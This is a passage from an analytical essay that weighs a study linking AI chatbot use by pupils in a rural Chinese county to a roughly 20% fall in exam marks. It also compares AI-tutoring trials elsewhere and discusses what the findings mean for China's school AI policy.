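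### Whether AI caused the fall

Stan wrote that the study does not show that AI caused the drop. Strömberg and colleagues say it does, provided that parallel trends hold. So the disagreement should be about whether that assumption is reasonable, and Strömberg and colleagues have a fair amount of evidence that it is.

In the ten months before pupils started using AI, their average exam marks differed from never-users' by only about 0.2%, and the two groups' marks moved together. Comparing new users with pupils who would start later, instead of with never-users, gave the same 20% loss. On county-wide exams, where every school used the same paper, the loss was about 23%, so it doesn't depend on how teachers set or marked their own tests. Never-users' marks were not clearly related to how many of their classmates used AI.

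None of these checks can rule out that a pupil did worse because of something else that happened in the month she started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, by Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, gives a plausible example. A child whose parents leave to work in another city might turn to AI for help and also start doing worse at school. Demombynes thinks such shocks probably played a very small part, but that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the published estimate.

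Getting a new phone could also explain the drop in marks. A boy who gets his first smartphone might install Doubao and several games on the same day, then do less homework and sleep less. This could also explain why pupils who spent more hours on AI lost more marks, if they spent more time on their phones in general.

The researchers' best reply to such objections is that the average mark of only five non-users in the whole sample fell by more than 20% over six months. Many pupils must have got phones or been separated from their parents in 2022 and 2023, when hardly any used AI, and their marks didn't collapse. Games also can't explain why homework marks went up. Something other than AI is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the loss, though a phone could still have added a few points to it.

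The loss is still surprisingly large. Pupils in the county study for about 42 to 44 hours a week, and the researchers estimate that AI cut this by only 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or 5–6%. They argue that exercises are an unusually effective way to learn and that pupils who skip them also learn less from later lessons. They add that pupils who outsource weekend homework probably outsource weekday work too. These explanations are plausible, but the data don't measure them directly.

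### Start dates before ChatGPT

Pupils had to remember when they first used AI, in some cases nearly three years later. Exam marks didn't begin falling before the reported start, as they would have if many pupils had given a date that was too late. If many gave a date that was too early, perhaps because they had registered and then ignored the app, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it really did. Some pupils may also have hidden their AI use in a survey their own teachers sent them. But the homework times of those who denied using it look just like those of pupils before AI, so probably not many lied.

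The earliest dates are a more serious problem. The researchers estimated that the loss after exactly five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. They also followed pupils who said they had started in October 2022 and saw a similar decline, which they take as a sign that pupils or teachers were adapting.

But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, and Doubao came out in August 2023. Weaker text generators existed in October 2022, but they seem unlikely to have cut teenagers' exam marks in a Chinese county by a quarter within months. If these pupils misremembered and started later, their losses in early 2023 should have been smaller than those of other users, but they were larger.

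The 25% figure therefore looks unreliable, and so does the conclusion that the penalty has shrunk. To a lesser extent, the same doubt applies to the entrance exam losses of 18% and 24%, because the pupils behind those figures must have started using AI by June 2023. It affects the 20% loss on monthly exams much less, since most users in the sample started in 2024 or 2025, when capable chatbots were free and easy to get.

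### Why 1.4 standard deviations is misleading

The researchers report that the 20% loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely marks are spread around their average). A loss of that size would take a pupil from the middle of the year group to roughly the bottom 8%. Effects in education research are rarely anywhere near that large.

The number is so large partly because it refers to each pupil's average across seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less than marks in a single subject, so the same fall in points comes to more standard deviations. For example, if one pupil gets 130 in maths and 90 in Chinese, and another gets 90 and 130, they are 40 points apart in each subject but both average 110. In this county, the spread of the averages was about half that of marks in one subject. For maths alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations,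 enough to take a pupil from the middle to about the bottom fifth. That is still a very large effect, and it is a better figure to compare with other studies.

The marks also seem oddly unrelated between subjects. In September 2022, pupils' averages had a standard deviation of about 11 points, while marks in a single subject over the whole period typically had one of about 29. That gap is close to what one would expect if marks in subjects such as maths and physics were almost uncorrelated, but in most schools they are fairly strongly correlated. Changes in exam difficulty from month to month may explain some of the gap.

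The family income data also look odd. About half of families appear to earn less than 500 yuan a month, in a county where GDP per head is around 3,500 yuan a month. Income plays little part in the main results, but other economists should be able to check the raw records before anyone bases national policy on them.

The researchers consider the county typical of most of China outside the richer coastal areas. Its income may be typical, but its classes have 50 to 60 pupils, which may make copying harder for teachers to spot than in smaller classes. The 20% loss could be quite different in Shanghai. Repeating the study in three or four other counties would be worthwhile, and any education bureau with digital homework and exam records could supply the data.

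### The survey of more than 320,000 pupils

Stan also describes a national survey of more than 320,000 Chinese pupils. Those who used AI at least three times a week scored lower than lighter users on memory, comprehension, analysis and creativity. Stan doesn't say who ran the survey, how large the gap was or whether pupils took tests or rated themselves.

Even with excellent tests, the survey could not show that AI lowered the scores, because weaker pupils may use AI more. Suppose that 500 pupils find school hard and average 60, while 500 others average 80, and that AI has no effect on anyone. If 300 of the struggling pupils and 100 of the others are heavy users, the heavy users will average 65 and the lighter users about 73, a gap of about 8 points that AI did not cause. Surveying 320,000 pupils instead of 1,000 would measure this gap more precisely but would not remove it.

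The OECD's latest PISA results raise the same problem. They cover more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and link AI use to lower scores, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, said AI should be a "scaffold, not a crutch". The link doesn't show which way pupils had used it. The study of one county is much smaller than either survey, but it gives better evidence of cause because it follows the same children before and after they start using AI.

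### Trials in which the tool withholds answers

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets a tool, which makes it much easier to tell whether the tool caused any difference between the groups. Few studies of AI in schools come close to that standard. Riley cites a Stanford University review that found credible evidence of cause and effect in only 20 of more than 800 studies.

A journal has retracted one widely read summary of the rest, as reported in Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). The paper, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, combined 51 studies and reported in May 2025 that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning, of 0.867 standard deviations. An article published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, said the paper had combined a lot of very low-quality research.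 Strömberg and colleagues cite the paper as background, but their own estimates don't depend on it.

The most useful trial for Chinese schools took place in Turkey, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high school pupils maths practice with or without AI, followed by an exam without it. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Another group used a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints rather than answers. They did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam as pupils without AI.

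The hints removed the harm but produced no measurable gain, even though practice marks rose by 127%. A company selling the hint-giving version could truthfully advertise that rise, and a school that checked nothing else would think the product was remarkably effective.

Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard University had fewer than 200 physics students take one lesson with a specially built AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. But the trial covered only two lessons, with tests soon afterwards, and Harvard students who have chosen physics are probably more willing to work through hints than an average 14-year-old.

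School pupils can gain too when adults run the sessions. In Nigeria, pupils who used a chatbot for English in a six-week after-school programme, guided by teachers, gained 0.31 standard deviations. Demombynes describes this gain as less than a quarter the size of the 1.4 loss in the Chinese county. The 0.84 figure for maths would be a fairer comparison, but it is still more than twice the Nigerian gain.

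### Newer trials with university students

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that even ordinary chatbots can help students learn. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. They all then took tests without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher straight after the study session.

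In October, Contractor and Reyes revised the paper and reported that a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This fits the Chinese results fairly well. But the students in the study had set aside time for the task and had someone watching them, whereas a teenager at home can finish in 20 minutes and go out.

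A much larger trial of an AI tutor built into courses at an American public university had worse results. It involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. According to the abstract quoted by Bartanen (2026) in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Students' activity on the university's learning platform fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from existing learning activities. The losses seemed greater among students who were the first in their families to attend university.

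If that explanation is right, schools have to know what pupils stop doing once they have an AI tutor, however good its answers or hints are. A Chinese school could check this fairly easily by counting how many exercises pupils complete and how often they ask the teacher for help, before and after it introduces the tutor.

In an Anthropic trial covered by The Decoder, people who learned new programming skills with AI scored 17% lower on a later test than those who learned without it, and they saved no meaningful time. Those who used AI to understand the task did not show the same drop in scores as those who copied its answers.

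### What happened when a government ran the software

Rural China has a longer record of trials of computer-assisted learning, in which software without generative AI sets exercises and gives feedback. Between 2010 and 2014, researchers including Di Mo and Scott Rozelle ran randomised trials that often found clear gains in maths and language. The gains were strong only where the people in charge followed the programme's rules and closely monitored pupils' computer use.

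One of these trials is particularly relevant to a national roll-out. Mo and colleagues assigned some schools to a programme run by a non-governmental organisation and others to the same programme run by a government agency. Pupils' results improved only in the schools where the organisation ran it. Officials were more likely to break the rules by using the software in place of normal lessons, and less likely to check on progress.

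In another trial, with more than 4,000 rural pupils, Yue Ma and colleagues gave some children extra practice on computers and others similar practice on paper. The computer practice helped, but little or no more than the paper practice did. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the extra practice, which pupils lose when a chatbot does their exercises.

Government programmes can work. In India, adaptive software has improved middle-school pupils' maths and Hindi, and the gains lasted. But the researchers also stress the importance of study time and close monitoring.

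### What the findings mean for China's policy

The county study measured what happened when teenagers used general-purpose chatbots with little supervision. It did not test lessons about AI. Its data end in June 2025, before the current rules required schools in Beijing, Hangzhou or Jiangsu to teach any hours of AI classes. Copying homework from a chatbot is different from learning how one works, so the 20% loss is not evidence against AI lessons.

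It also did not test tools that refuse to give answers, such as the AI agent at Qinqing High School. That agent is more like the hint-giving version in Turkey, which is some reason to expect less harm at the school, though the Turkish exam results don't suggest large gains.

The results offer some support for the Generative AI Use Guide's stricter limits on younger pupils, since junior high pupils lost more than senior high pupils. But the study didn't include primary pupils, who face the strictest limit. The guide's advice against copying AI output into homework looks well founded at every secondary grade, though the county's experience suggests that advice alone doesn't stop pupils from copying.

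Strömberg and colleagues point out that free tutoring tools already exist in China and that most pupils in the county chose quick answers instead. They propose telling pupils about the long-term harm of outsourcing their work, giving more weight to closed-book tests, and having parents and teachers monitor how long pupils spend on homework instead of the marks they get for it.

The case for more closed-book testing is weaker in China than elsewhere. These pupils outsourced their homework even though they already took such exams every month and the zhongkao and gaokao would largely decide their futures. Monitoring how long pupils spend on homework is a better idea, but only until they find out about it. A pupil can copy the answers in ten minutes, play a game with the page still open, and submit the work after an hour. Pupils would find it harder to cheat if they did some of their homework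 at school with a teacher in the room, though this would take up more of the staff's time.

### Whether AI lessons could reduce outsourcing

Some pupils probably outsource schoolwork to AI because they don't realise that they learn less when they do, and lessons about AI might help them. The pupils in Turkey whose exam marks suffered did not think they had learned less. In the Chinese county, the decline took about six months, so a pupil might not connect her lower marks with an app she had installed months earlier.

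A pupil can understand how a language model works and still use one to finish politics homework. Most of China's AI curriculum covers data, models and building things, which has little to do with whether pupils use AI for homework. Jake Baskin, who heads the American Computer Science Teachers Association, responded to the retraction of the ChatGPT paper by calling for pupils to learn how the technology works as well as how to use it. That is a good argument for AI lessons, but it doesn't show that they would change what pupils do at home.

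Schools are already trying to influence how pupils use AI. Xinhua reports that teachers at a primary school in Shenyang encourage pupils to treat AI as a learning assistant, not an answer machine. Zou reports that Miaoxi Primary School in rural Hunan holds class meetings on how to use AI and talks to parents more often. Neither report includes figures on homework or exam results, so it is unclear whether these efforts worked.

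In the Estonian experiment, students who had read about ChatGPT's limits still accepted its wrong answers. This is a reason for doubt, although the experiment tested students' judgement and not whether they outsourced their work to AI.

A county could test AI lessons directly. The one in the study has 524 classes, and its education bureau could randomly choose half of them for four extra lessons. Pupils might see how exam marks changed for those who outsourced their work to AI, practise asking a chatbot for a hint, and then solve a similar problem with the screen off. The other classes would have four ordinary AI lessons, so that any difference would come from the content rather than the extra attention. After six months, the bureau could compare closed-book exam marks in all subjects. It should ignore homework marks, since these would probably fall when a pupil stopped copying.
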